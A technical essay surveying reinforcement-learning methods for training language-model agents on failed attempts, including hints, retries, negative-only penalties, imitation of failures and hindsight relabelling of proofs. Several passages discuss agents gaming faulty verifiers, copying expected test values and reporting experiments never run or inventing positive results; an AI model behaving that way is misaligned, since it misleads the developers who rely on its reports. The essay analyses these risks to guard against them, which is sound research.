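A different problem is that a hint that leaks the answer can lead a model to report a result instead of producing it. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this happening in a customer-service task, where a small model's hint contained another agent's reasoning, including order numbers, prices and refund amounts. When the hint left out that reasoning, the same model looked up the order, confirmed the exchange with the customer and carried it out. The model had a hint both times, so the example doesn't show whether either behavior would persist after training.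 But if a verifier read only the final report and accepted such an attempt, and the developer then removed the hint and trained on the attempt, a research agent would be learning to report experiments it never ran.

Developers can at least measure how often a model's output at evaluation reveals the information supplied in training. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) did this and found no increase as training went on.

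A higher score does not prove that the agent learned anything from the hint. On-policy self-distillation trains a model to match the word-by-word predictions of a copy of itself that can see a worked solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found that copies without the solution often taught just as well or better. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found that showing the copy the solution to a different problem sometimes worked better than showing it the correct one. Training with hints under GRPO is a different method, but it would be worth running the same control by training a second agent with hints from other problems and measuring how much of the gain remains.

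### Replacing only the part that failed

One short stretch can make a long attempt fail, so Hou and colleagues replace only that stretch. A stronger model reads one failed attempt and the verifier's feedback, chooses a point in the attempt, and writes three alternative segments from there, each up to about 30% as long as an average attempt. The agent in training then tries three times to finish the task from the end of each segment. Hou and colleagues discard segments that never lead to a success and train the agent to imitate the others, with more weight on those that led to success more often.

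One task was to fix a division-by-zero error in Dask, a Python library, that occurred when a user wrote an empty array to disk. The failed attempt had fixed the reported example but not the underlying function. One inserted segment changed only the outer interface, and none of its continuations succeeded. A second was spent investigating the cause, and one of its three continuations succeeded. A third protected the function that writes the data, and all three of its continuations succeeded. The second and third segments received training weights of about 0.12 and 0.88.

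The agent's own continuations guard against dependence here, since they show whether it can use a segment. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent trained this way solved 25.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, compared with 15.9% for plain GRPO. Requesting a complete solution from the stronger model whenever every attempt at a task failed, and training on the solutions that succeeded, gave 19.7%. Having the agent imitate the stronger model's successful solutions before GRPO began gave 24.4%, but used more computation. On training tasks that the agent had at first failed, a single unaided attempt succeeded 18.9% of the time, compared with 8.1% for GRPO and 15.9% when complete solutions were requested during training.

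Those complete solutions did worse even though the stronger model succeeded on 55.1% of its tries with them and on only 30.7% with segments. Counting successes is therefore a poor way to judge this kind of help. Checking the segments also mattered, because imitating a single unchecked segment gave only 21.2%. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews an experiment by Kara and Ersoy that also favours local correction. In self-distillation, feedback that kept a model's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones beat the full reference solution by 5.27 points.

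The method needs a model stronger than the one being trained, but no reference solution. Hou and colleagues used a stronger model with 122 billion parameters. A laboratory training its most capable agent has no stronger model to use.

Extra attempts also give a faulty verifier more chances to accept a wrong one. If it accepts 1% of wrong attempts at random, it will accept at least one of nine wrong continuations 8.6% of the time, which would put a false success in about 53 of the 615 failed groups. With four hints and 16 attempts per hint, 47% of groups would contain a false success. A hint writer makes this worse, because its reward depends on getting some attempts accepted, so it could learn to write hints that steer the agent towards tricking the verifier.

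### A second try that sees the first

A developer without a reference solution or a stronger model can still use the failed attempt and any feedback on it. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model write a reflection on what went wrong, then try again with the reflection in context. The reflection gets the same reward as the second attempt. If that attempt succeeds, the model also learns to reproduce it without the reflection.

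They tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, without telling the models the rules. With roughly equal training compute, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 87%, against 6% with plain GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model reached 20%, against 4%. Qwen reached 59% when the second attempt saw the raw record of the first and a generic request to improve, instead of a reflection. Qwen's gain on Sokoban is large, but a model that doesn't know the rules can learn a lot from one good sentence about them, and an agent stuck on an open conjecture usually knows the rules already. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require several searches, Qwen's gain was much smaller, from 0.45 to 0.56.

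The method also stores reflections that led to a success and shows them to the model on later tasks. This helped Qwen on one of the three tasks. Olmo did slightly better at Sokoban without the stored reflections (24%), and Shi and colleagues suspect that inaccurate early lessons remained among them. *Towards Effective Experiential Learning* (2026) also feeds lessons from earlier attempts into training, but gradually reduces the share of examples that include them, so the model increasingly has to work without them.

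*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) skips the reflection. When a software agent's patch fails its tests, the method restores the original code and gives the agent the failed patch and the test output for a new attempt. Each attempt keeps its own reward, so a failed first try scores 0 and a successful retry scores 1. The advantage compares all attempts at the same issue, including retries.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent trained this way solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt, compared with 38.9% for plain GRPO. Within two attempts, it solved 52.8%, compared with 48.5%. The first-attempt comparison is better evidence that the agent itself improved, because the second attempt gets feedback from the benchmark's own tests. It is still only moderate evidence, since Liufu and colleagues report one training run per method, the retries used extra training compute, and they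 chose the checkpoint partly by its results on 100 of the 500 test tasks.

They also compared a retry that sees the failure with a fresh attempt that does not. These are the shares of failed issues that the second attempt solved:

| Agent | Second try sees the failure | Fresh second try |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| After plain GRPO | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| After FC-SWE | 19.0% | 17.0% |

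Seeing the failure made the agent's second try worse until it had trained on such retries. Even after that training, the failed patch alone did not help (15.7%), and the agent benefited only when the test output was included. When Liufu and colleagues withheld both the patch and the test output during training but supplied them at evaluation, the recovery rate fell from 19.0% to 12.6%, while first-attempt success fell only from 41.7% to 40.4%.

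In another variant, a failed first try received full credit if the retry succeeded. Recovery fell from 20.4% to 17.7% and success within two attempts fell from 54.8% to 51.8%, each measured with a single sampling seed. Shared credit is a bad idea for a research agent in any case, because it would reward submitting a worthless first attempt just to get the verifier's feedback.

The worst result came from keeping the shared credit and also removing the penalties for invalid tool calls and malformed reasoning. Success during training fell from 76.6% at step 28 to 2.3% at step 31. The collapse shows that the penalties stabilised training with shared credit. Separate rewards were not tested without the penalties, so we don't know whether training would have collapsed in that case too.

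For the research agent, the gain depends on how much the feedback reveals. If feedback raised the success rate of a retry tenfold, to 0.01, then 16 retries per task would produce a success on about 91 of the 615 failed tasks. A bare rejection is unlikely to help that much, whereas a Lean error message identifies the step that failed. Detailed feedback is risky because test output can include the expected values, which the agent can copy into its next answer without solving the task. The developer can guard against this by showing the agent results from one set of tests and scoring the retry on another.

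## Learn directly from failed attempts

Hints and retries get their training signal from new attempts, so most of the original failures go unused. A developer can also train on the failures themselves, by penalizing them or by having a model imitate the good work they contain.

### Where the probability goes

A language model gives every candidate $v$ for the next word a score $z_v$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

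$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so lowering one of them must raise others. To penalize a sampled candidate $y$, training moves the logits against the gradient of $\log \pi_y$. That gradient is $1-\pi_y$ for $y$ itself and $-\pi_v$ for every other candidate. With a learning rate $\eta$, the logits therefore change by

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\,\pi_v \quad (v \neq y)$$

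Suppose a model chooses among three answers with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and is penalized for giving the first, which is wrong. With a learning rate of 1, the logits change by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. Multiplying each probability by $e$ to the power of its change gives 0.402, 0.405 and 0.111, and dividing by their sum gives about (0.44, 0.44, 0.12). The second answer gains 0.14 and the third only 0.02. The penalty doesn't show which of the other two answers is right, so most of the probability taken from the first goes to the one that was already more likely.

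*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia et al., 2025) derives nearly the same rule and points out that it protects what the model already knows. If a wrong solution contains a word that the model had a 99% chance of writing, such as standard notation, the penalty lowers that word's logit by only 0.01. The penalties also stop once the model no longer makes the error.

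Penalizing an unlikely answer has a very different effect. If the model in the example gives the third answer and is penalized for it, the probabilities become about (0.71, 0.26, 0.03). The leading answer gains probability, and the second answer loses some even though it wasn't penalized. *SPS* (2026) and *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) both call this squeezing, and warn that repeated penalties like this concentrate the model on one answer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), which concerns training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, weakens the penalty only once the rejected answer is already very unlikely.

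Penalties also do almost nothing for a correct answer that the model rarely gives. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.399, and the right one with probability 0.001. Penalizing the first wrong answer raises the second to 0.596 but the right one only to 0.001003. A penalty can suppress a known error and preserve plausible alternatives, but the model must already assign those alternatives substantial probability.

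### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues tested how far penalties alone can take a model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 competition problems, with eight attempts per problem. One run learned only from the correct attempts and another only from the wrong ones. These were the results on the test problems of the same benchmark, MATH:

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
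|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% |

The model that learned only from wrong answers, with no reward for correct ones, did almost as well as GRPO when given one attempt. Given 256 attempts, it still solved as many problems as it had before training, while the model that learned only from correct answers solved fewer. On the harder AIME 2025 competition, the model trained on wrong answers also scored higher than GRPO at 256 attempts (53.3% against 50.0%), but the gap is only one problem out of 30.

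The two runs differed because training used only a few samples. Averaged over everything the model could write, rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones push in the same direction, since the two probabilities sum to 1 and raising one lowers the other. With a few samples, rewarding one correct solution lowers the probability of everything else, including correct solutions the model did not happen to write, whereas penalizing one wrong solution raises the probability of everything else, including those unsampled correct solutions.

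The starting rate of 63% also matters here because, when a wrong answer loses probability, the right one is often the next most likely. A second model, with 4 billion parameters, reached 94.0% in its mode without extended reasoning after training on wrong attempts alone. It had scored 94.5% with extended reasoning before this training, so the penalties gave it access to an ability it already had.

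Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that when they trained a model on wrong attempts alone, its performance declined after hundreds of steps. They recommend keeping the rewards for correct attempts at a tenth of their usual weight. With this change, performance did not decline, and the model solved 76.6% of the MATH problems in one attempt and 96.7% when given 256 attempts.

The finding depended on the model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Penalties alone matched ordinary training over 32 attempts only on a mathematics-trained Qwen model from the family Zhu and colleagues had used. A distilled DeepSeek model got worse when trained only on successes or only on failures. An 8-billion-parameter base model made no steady progress on penalties alone and eventually produced garbled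 text, because each penalty moved some probability to irrelevant words. When trained only on successes, the same model learned to guess answers without reasoning.

Tang and colleagues also found that penalizing the likely words in a wrong attempt more heavily kept the model's output varied, while penalizing the unlikely words more heavily made it narrower, as expected from the three-answer example. They used this finding to build a training method that adds extra penalties for likely words in wrong attempts and extra rewards for unlikely words in correct ones. Averaged over five benchmarks, it beat a strong GRPO variant by 3.3 to 4.6 points on the three models. The extra penalties and rewards have to fade during training, because training can collapse if they stay too long.

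### Penalties when every attempt fails

None of this helps much with an all-fail group if every attempt gets the same penalty. When the model can only produce wrong answers, each penalty moves probability from one wrong answer to the others, and over many samples these shifts cancel out, leaving only sampling noise. In the three-answer example, if all three answers are wrong, the first answer's logit falls by 0.4 in the 60% of cases where the model gives it and rises by 0.6 in the other 40%, so its average change is zero.

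To get a signal from such a group, the penalties have to differ. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, make them depend on confidence in a method called LENS. For each attempt $i$ they compute $c_i$, the model's average probability per word (a geometric mean). In an all-fail group of $G$ attempts, the reward is then

$$r_i = -\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{c_i}{2c_{\max} - c_i}$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest confidence in the group. In a group of 16, the most confident wrong attempt gets −1/16, and one with half its confidence gets a third of that penalty. Feng and colleagues derive the form of this penalty from treating the policy as a model of which answers are correct. Such a model should lose most for being confidently wrong.

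The experiments used MATH and two models, with 16 attempts per group. In a plain GRPO run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about 45% of groups were all-fail early in training and about 35% at the end. With LENS, Llama solved 56.6% of the test problems in one attempt and 75.3% in sixteen, compared with 54.1% and 72.7% with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 1.5 points in one attempt and 1.8 in sixteen. These results are averages over two runs. A single-run comparison on other training data suggests that most of the gain came from the all-fail groups. Changing the rewards only in those groups raised one-attempt success from 56.9% to 58.1%, and the full method reached 58.6%.

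LENS has the side effect of making some wrong attempts more likely, which matters more for research agents than for models trained on mathematics. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a wrong attempt with below-average confidence gets a positive advantage. This assumes that unusual attempts are more promising than habitual ones, which is reasonable when the model keeps making the same mistake. But low confidence can also be a sign of muddled work.

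Feng and colleagues keep this effect small by giving all-fail groups a quarter of the normal weight. With their settings, the advantages in an all-fail group can add up to at most about a sixtieth of those in a group with one success. But the developer in our example has about sixty all-fail groups for every group with a success, so confidence could influence training almost as much as real successes do. I would lower the weight further in that case.

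### Checks that can refute but not confirm

Penalizing an attempt requires only a trustworthy rejection, and in research a rejection is often easier to trust than an acceptance. A conjecture with a thousand confirming cases is still unproven, and a single counterexample refutes it. An analysis that fails to reproduce its own headline number is wrong, but reproducing the number doesn't rule out bad data. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call this one-sided verifiability in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*.

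The experiments used three kinds of check: the public tests that come with programming problems, rules that a logic puzzle's answer must satisfy, and a language model that searches for errors in mathematical solutions. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, every answer rejected by the tests or rules was wrong, as were 95.8% of those rejected by the error-searching model. Between 21% and 73% of accepted answers were also wrong. The gap in reliability between rejections and acceptances is even wider for the faulty verifier in our running example. About 91% of the attempts it accepts are wrong, but 99.95% of its rejections would be right even if it also rejected half of the correct attempts.

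In formal proofs, by contrast, acceptances are more reliable than rejections, because Lean doesn't accept invalid proofs but can reject a correct argument that the agent failed to formalize. Learning only from rejections therefore suits experiments and data analysis better than formal mathematics.

Xu and colleagues' method, NOPO, penalizes the rejected attempts and gives the accepted ones no reward at all. It has two safeguards. The penalty on an attempt fades as that attempt becomes less likely than it was under the starting model, which limits squeezing. Its strength is

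$$2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the attempt's probabilities under the current and starting models, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the penalty fades. The strength starts at 1, and with $\beta = 1$ it has dropped to 0.18 when the attempt is ten times less likely. The other safeguard multiplies all penalties in a group by the share of its attempts that the check accepted. If some attempts survived, the probability has somewhere sensible to go. If none did, the weight is zero.

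NOPO was compared with GRPO and the weighted method of Zhu and colleagues on five benchmarks of code, logic and mathematics. With 16 attempts per problem, a 4-billion-parameter model solved an average of 52.9% of problems with NOPO, 50.7% with the weighted method, 48.9% with GRPO and 46.9% before training. The ranking was the same for an 8-billion-parameter model. NOPO scored below GRPO only on mathematics with the larger model, where the check caught just 9% of wrong answers, leaving few to penalize.

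NOPO's advantage depends heavily on the number of attempts. On the CodeContests programming benchmark, GRPO solved 37.2% of problems in one attempt and NOPO only 26.9%, barely above the untrained model's 25.0%. With 512 attempts per problem, NOPO solved 67.0%, the untrained model 51.1% and GRPO 48.5%. One success in 512 attempts would be excellent for an open problem, but somebody has to recognize it, which is difficult in the cases NOPO was designed for, where no easy check can confirm an answer. NOPO makes most sense when a slow, resource-intensive check can examine the remaining candidates.

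NOPO also protects less against a recurring trick than it may appear to. The softmax rule implies that an answer that always passes will gain probability whenever training penalizes the others, in proportion to how common it is. A trick that appears in 1% of attempts would gain ten times as much probability as a correct solution that appears in 0.1%. Withholding the reward removes the large advantage that a lone false success gets under GRPO, but the developer still has to fix the trick.

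NOPO gives zero weight to groups in which every attempt fails, so it would learn nothing from 615 of the 625 groups if the verifier were perfect. In the other ten, it would penalize about 150 failed attempts, which GRPO already does. NOPO is useful because it still works when the verifier is bad, but it does little about the shortage of successes.

All of this evidence comes from short reasoning tasks that the models could often solve. Tang and colleagues say they did not test agents. A research agent's attempt may run to a hundred steps, and penalizing the final result penalizes a sound literature search as well as a faulty analysis. The agent may also become more likely to stop early if stopping carries no penalty of its own.

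### Imitating failed attempts

The good steps in a long failed attempt are the reason to imitate it. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, tested this with agents that work through a computer's command line. They turned questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into tasks with automatic tests, had several strong models attempt them, and trained smaller Qwen models to imitate the records. These are the scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of command-line tasks:

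| Training data | 32B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.1% | 3.5% |
| 8,100 successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.4% | 5.6% |
| 8,100 successful attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.6% | 10.5% |

The larger model learned slightly more from 2,500 failures than from over three times as many successes. The smaller model learned very little from the failures.

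The comparison does not show that training on failures works as well as training on successes, because the teacher, the number of attempts and the tasks all differ. Claude was the better agent but a poor teacher here, because it solved tasks in few steps and rarely looked at a file before changing it. Only 2.5% of its actions followed a relevant inspection, compared with 14.1% in DeepSeek's failed attempts. When Yang and colleagues told Claude to inspect first, the share rose to 6.6%, and the 32-billion-parameter model trained on the new successes scored 19.5%, so the earlier 15.4% was a weak baseline.

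Two smaller sets of DeepSeek's own successes give a fairer comparison, though their tasks differ too. The larger model reached 13.8% after training on 1,100 randomly chosen successes on hard tasks, and 19.1% after training on 1,700 successes without any error messages. Its score after training on the failures falls between these. The smaller model reached 7.1% and 7.9% on the two sets, about twice its score with the failures. Apparently, a sufficiently capable model can learn working habits from failed attempts, but a weaker one needs successful examples.

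Checking the state of the system seems to have been the habit that mattered most. When Yang and colleagues left DeepSeek's inspection steps visible in its successful attempts but stopped training the model to produce them, the larger model's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. There was less evidence that learning to recover from errors helped, though that is the more obvious lesson of a failure. The model did slightly worse when trained on the longest successful attempts at each task, which contained more errors and repairs, than when trained on the shortest.

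*Terminal-World* (2026) tested this more directly, with a training set of 5,700 attempts that included both successes and failures. Removing the failures hurt models of 8 and 14 billion parameters more than shrinking the dataset did. Keeping the failures but penalizing them was worse still. The paper's explanation is that the failures cover harder tasks and contain more repairs. The softmax rule suggests another reason why penalizing them did harm. If a different model wrote the attempts, as is usual in this kind of training, many of their words were already unlikely for the student, and penalizing unlikely words shifts probability onto the most likely ones.

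*Beyond Where to Look* (2026) takes the opposite view for reasoning about images. It trains a model to imitate an expert model only when the expert is right, because copying the expert's mistakes would contradict the reward for correct answers. The failures it penalizes come from the trained model's own attempts, which fits the softmax arithmetic well. Imitating the expert only when it is right makes more sense for short answers than for long attempts, because much of the work in a long failed attempt can be sound.

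In an experiment close to real research, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) trained agents to improve other language models and found that both how the agent worked and whether it succeeded mattered. Selecting training attempts by the quality of the agent's behavior alone gave an overall score of 30.7, selecting by outcome alone gave 26.1, and requiring both gave 53.3. *Meta-Task* (2026) likewise improved a 32-billion-parameter model by 3.3 points after discarding about a third of its successful attempts, mostly ones that took shortcuts or were too short to teach much. Successful attempts in which the agent also worked well are clearly the best data, but a developer with only ten successes can't be so selective.

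A compromise is to train on successful runs and keep the failed experiments in them. *RSI-Prime* (2026), which also trains agents to train models, selects runs whose final model closes more than half the gap between a base model and its official instruction-tuned version, and leaves the failed experiments in the record. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) notes that selecting only successful records can remove wrong turns and failed repairs. This approach preserves them, though it still requires the run as a whole to succeed.

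Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, were far less strict. They collected two attempts at each of 1,535 tasks and kept 2,852 of the 3,070 attempts. Their teacher model solved half of a sample of these tasks, so nearly half of the training set probably consists of failures. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on it rose from 41.6% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They did not train a version without the failures, so the result shows only that a model can improve a lot with a large share of failures in its training data.

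In all the experiments with a known teacher, the attempts came from a different model than the one being trained. A research agent that imitates its own failures without selecting among them gains nothing on average, because it is learning to do what it already does. Uniform penalties cancel for the same reason. To benefit from the failures, the developer must either select the better-conducted ones or use them to train a different model.

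### Which failures suit which use

The best failures to penalize are errors that the agent itself makes often and that a reliable check has shown to be wrong, on tasks where some other attempts passed the check. It is better not to penalize rare errors. Crashes caused by the computing environment are also better not penalized, because the agent did not cause the resulting score of zero.

Imitation suits long failed attempts that include careful inspection and sensible experiments, especially those by a stronger agent on tasks the student can't yet solve. It works better with a large student, and probably with successful attempts mixed in. The developer should exclude any false final message from training, or the model may learn to report failed work as complete.

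The agent should learn to imitate attempts that produce valid negative results, including their final reports. Penalizing these attempts would make the agent less likely to run sound experiments and more likely to do whatever else it already tends to do when an idea fails, which may include inventing a positive result.

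## Relabel failed proof attempts as proofs of other theorems

Imitating a failed attempt trains an agent to repeat work that missed its goal. Hindsight relabelling keeps the work but replaces the goal with one the attempt reached.

The idea comes from robotics. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) compare it to learning from a hockey shot that misses the net to the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target out of reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The policy received the target as part of its input. After each try, the algorithm stored every movement twice, once with the original target and once with the object's final position as the target, so that the second copy counted as a success.

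The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none of them without it. In a simpler test, an agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. It succeeded on strings of up to 13 bits (8,192 possible strings) without relabelling and up to 50 bits (about $10^{15}$) with it.

The best new goals were positions that the object reached later in the same try, and the worst were positions drawn from the whole of training. Performance also fell when relabelled copies outnumbered the originals by more than eight to one. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rewarding the arm for moving the object closer to the target, but this failed on every task, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

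### Why formal proof suits relabelling

Relabelling requires knowing exactly what a failed attempt achieved. A simulator records where a puck stopped, but it is often unclear what a failed research project established. Formal proof is the clearest exception, because every valid derivation proves some statement, and a proof checker can confirm it even if the search never reached its target. No language model has to judge the result, unlike in *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), where a model reads a failed Lean proof and writes a simpler problem and a solution to it.

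A failed search can still prove other statements. It may derive new facts from known ones, or split the target into subgoals and prove some of them. *Aristotle* (2025), by the Harmonic Team, describes a system that trains on proved subgoals as if each were the main theorem. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it combined many techniques, so the result is weak evidence for relabelling in particular. *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (2025) applies a similar idea to the proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and obtains 4.7 million theorems from their intermediate states.

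The new theorem has to include any assumptions the search made. If the search assumed $P$ and derived $Q$, it proved "$P$ implies $Q$", not $Q$.

The developer also has to replace the old goal with the new one in the model's input. An agent that imitates all its own attempts unchanged learns nothing on average, but pairing the same steps with the theorem they proved teaches it how to prove that theorem. If the developer rewarded the agent for proving that theorem but left the old goal in the input, the agent would learn to prove something other than what it was asked to prove.

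### Learning when no proof succeeds

*Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (Aygün, Orseau and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to theorem proving. To prove a conjecture, the prover adds its negation to the axioms and combines the resulting statements, called clauses, until it derives the empty clause, which represents a contradiction. A neural network scores the clauses to help choose which to process next.

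Training this network normally requires a finished proof, in which the clauses that led to the contradiction are positive examples and the others are negative. Aygün and colleagues also used unfinished searches, by treating a clause $D$ that a search had derived as its goal. If the search had started with the negation of $D$ as an extra assumption, it would have been only a few steps from a contradiction when it reached $D$. The clauses that led to $D$ are therefore positive examples for that goal.

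They tested the method on 1,116 conjectures from a standard library and compared it with E, a conventional prover with almost two decades of development behind it:

| Prover | Conjectures proved |
|---|---|
| Basic search, no learning | 490 |
| Learning from finished proofs only | 753 |
| Learning with relabelling | 949 |
| E, one hour per conjecture | 935 |
| E, up to seven days per conjecture | 972 |

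Relabelling helped most where successes were rare. In one domain of 143 conjectures, the basic search proved 6, learning from finished proofs raised this to 8, and relabelling raised it to 86. In a domain of nine conjectures, the first two methods proved none and relabelling proved all nine. This is the best evidence that relabelling can help when every attempt fails. The prover trained on the same conjectures it was tested on, so the results measure progress on a fixed list rather than on unseen problems. A developer with 625 open problems wants that kind of progress.

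### The algorithm step by step

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, used relabelling to train a prover and a generator of conjectures together. Both are the same small language model, which starts with random weights and knows only the axioms of one domain. It proposes a conjecture and then searches for a proof. In the first batches it proved only 10–20% of its conjectures. The algorithm extracts training data from the search as follows:

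1. Find every point in the search tree where a forward step proved some statement.
2. Trace the path back up the tree until it meets a backward step, because backward steps change the goal.
3. Make the proved statement the goal of that path.
4. Delete the steps that its proof does not need.
5. Keep the result only if the statement is new.
6. Train the prover on the steps and the conjecture generator on the statement.

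Suppose the model conjectures that $2+1=0$. No search can prove this, because it is false. In the arithmetic that Poesia and colleagues use, $s(n)$ is the number after $n$, so 1 is $s(0)$ and 3 is $s(2)$. Two axioms define addition: $n+0=n$ and $n+s(m)=s(n+m)$. A failed search might contain these steps:

| Step | Statement proved | Needed for 2 + 1 = 3? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2+1=s(2+0)$, by the second axiom | Yes |
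| 2 | $0+0=0$, by the first axiom | No |
| 3 | $2+0=2$, by the first axiom | Yes |
| 4 | $2+1=s(2)=3$, by putting step 3 into step 1 | Yes |

The algorithm changes the goal to $2+1=3$ and deletes step 2. The prover gets three examples, each showing the next step in proving $2+1=3$, and the generator gets an example of a true statement. The other lines can also become theorems if they are new. Poesia and colleagues report hundreds of new true statements from each search.

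They also estimate how hard each statement is from the probability that the current policy would write its proof. If the policy would choose the three steps with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the proof's probability is 0.01. They label a statement hard if its proof is among the least likely 10%, trivial if it is among the most likely 50%, and easy otherwise. The generator learns to produce conjectures of a requested difficulty.

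Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds of 200 conjectures in each of three domains: arithmetic, propositional logic and group theory. Without relabelling, the generator drifted towards easy conjectures in all three. In arithmetic, the share of conjectures proved then rose sharply, but only because the generator was adding needless assumptions to statements such as $0=0$. The success rate alone was therefore a misleading measure of progress.

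With relabelling, the agents' conjectures stayed challenging. The agents also got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and a Lean teaching game, but it's unclear how much relabelling contributed to this, because the comparison without relabelling covers only the agents' own conjectures.

The harder conjectures were mostly just longer. One of the hardest in group theory was that if $e=(g^{-1})^2$, then $e^2=e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$, where $e$ is the identity element. The agent had no library of earlier results and had to start every proof from the axioms, so it could not build towards deeper theorems.

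### Store the theorems, discard the old examples

In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) gave their agent such a library. The agent works in a Hilbert system, a minimal form of propositional logic with three axioms and one rule, which derives $Y$ from $X$ and $X \to Y$. It places formulas on a stack and combines them. Whenever the stack holds a single formula, the agent has proved that formula, whatever it set out to prove.

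The algorithm trains for one round on the steps that led to each proved formula, then discards them. It stores the formula itself permanently as a goal for the agent to attempt again. Keeping the formula makes sense because a theorem stays true, and discarding the steps makes sense because they came from a weaker policy.

After several rounds, the algorithm turns some stored theorems into lemmas that the agent can use in a single step. It first removes special cases of other theorems. For example, $(A \to B) \to (A \to B)$ is unnecessary if the store contains $A \to A$. It then prefers theorems that the agent has trouble proving again, estimating the chance of success as

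$$\hat p = \frac{m+1}{n+2}$$

where $n$ is the number of tries and $m$ the number of successes. A theorem that failed in its only try scores 0.33, while one that failed 18 times scores 0.05 and gets priority.

The agent found tens of thousands of theorems, including 9 of 30 textbook problems. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved about 7 of the 30 in one attempt each, and it proved more when the prompt included the agent's 38 lemmas. The numbers are small and the logic is very simple, and Ota and colleagues leave richer systems to future work. But the GPT-5 test is valuable because it checks whether the by-products help with problems that somebody else chose.

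### Trivial facts

A proof checker accepts any correct proof, even of a trivial statement like $0=0$. If each of the 9,990 failed attempts in the running example were a formal proof attempt that produced 20 by-products, the developer would have about 200,000 relabelled proofs and ten proofs of target theorems. Most of the by-products would probably be routine.

Poesia and colleagues keep only new statements, because searches constantly rediscover facts like $0=0$. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), which generates conjectures directly, also compares them with Mathlib and tests whether aesop, an automatic Lean tactic, can prove them. Aygün and colleagues had so many clauses that they sampled them by size. Some clauses had over 6,000 symbols, and they favored small ones because the real target, the empty clause, has size zero.

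None of these filters measures a theorem's value. A novelty filter rejects a repeat of $0=0$ but accepts $0+0=0$ and then $0+0+0=0$. Removing special cases would catch some of these. A statement that aesop fails to prove may be hard only because it is long. A filter also has to suit the model. The proof of $2+1=3$ is useful to a model with random weights but not to one that already knows arithmetic. For a strong agent, a better test is how probable the proof is under its current policy, although a proof can also be improbable because it is roundabout.

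### Theorems far from the target

A relabelled theorem can be new and difficult and still not help with the target. The clearest evidence comes from a related method, in which a model invents practice problems instead of relabelling failures. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on about 3,300 Lean problems. When the model invented problems without seeing the unsolved targets, many were hard but solvable, yet the prover solved no more targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

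Showing the model an unsolved target each time helped substantially, but the invented problems eventually degenerated. Over 80% had conclusions joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Bailey and colleagues therefore had a frozen copy of the model score each problem for relevance and clarity. This stopped the degeneration and raised the estimated long-run solve rate from 65.5% to 67.1%. That gain is small given that their estimates varied by about 1.1 points, and most of the benefit came from showing the model the targets.

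Relabelled proofs already have some of this connection, because the search that produced them was directed at the target. Proved subgoals are probably the closest to it. Scoring proofs for relevance could improve the selection further, but it reintroduces a fallible judge, which formal proof had made unnecessary. That judge could also reject useful lemmas because they look ugly. One of the lemmas that helped GPT-5 takes twelve letters and eleven arrows to write out. It has the form $(P \to (Q \to D)) \to (P \to D)$, where $P$ is $A \to (B \to C)$ and $Q$ is a formula that already follows from $P$ by one of the axioms.

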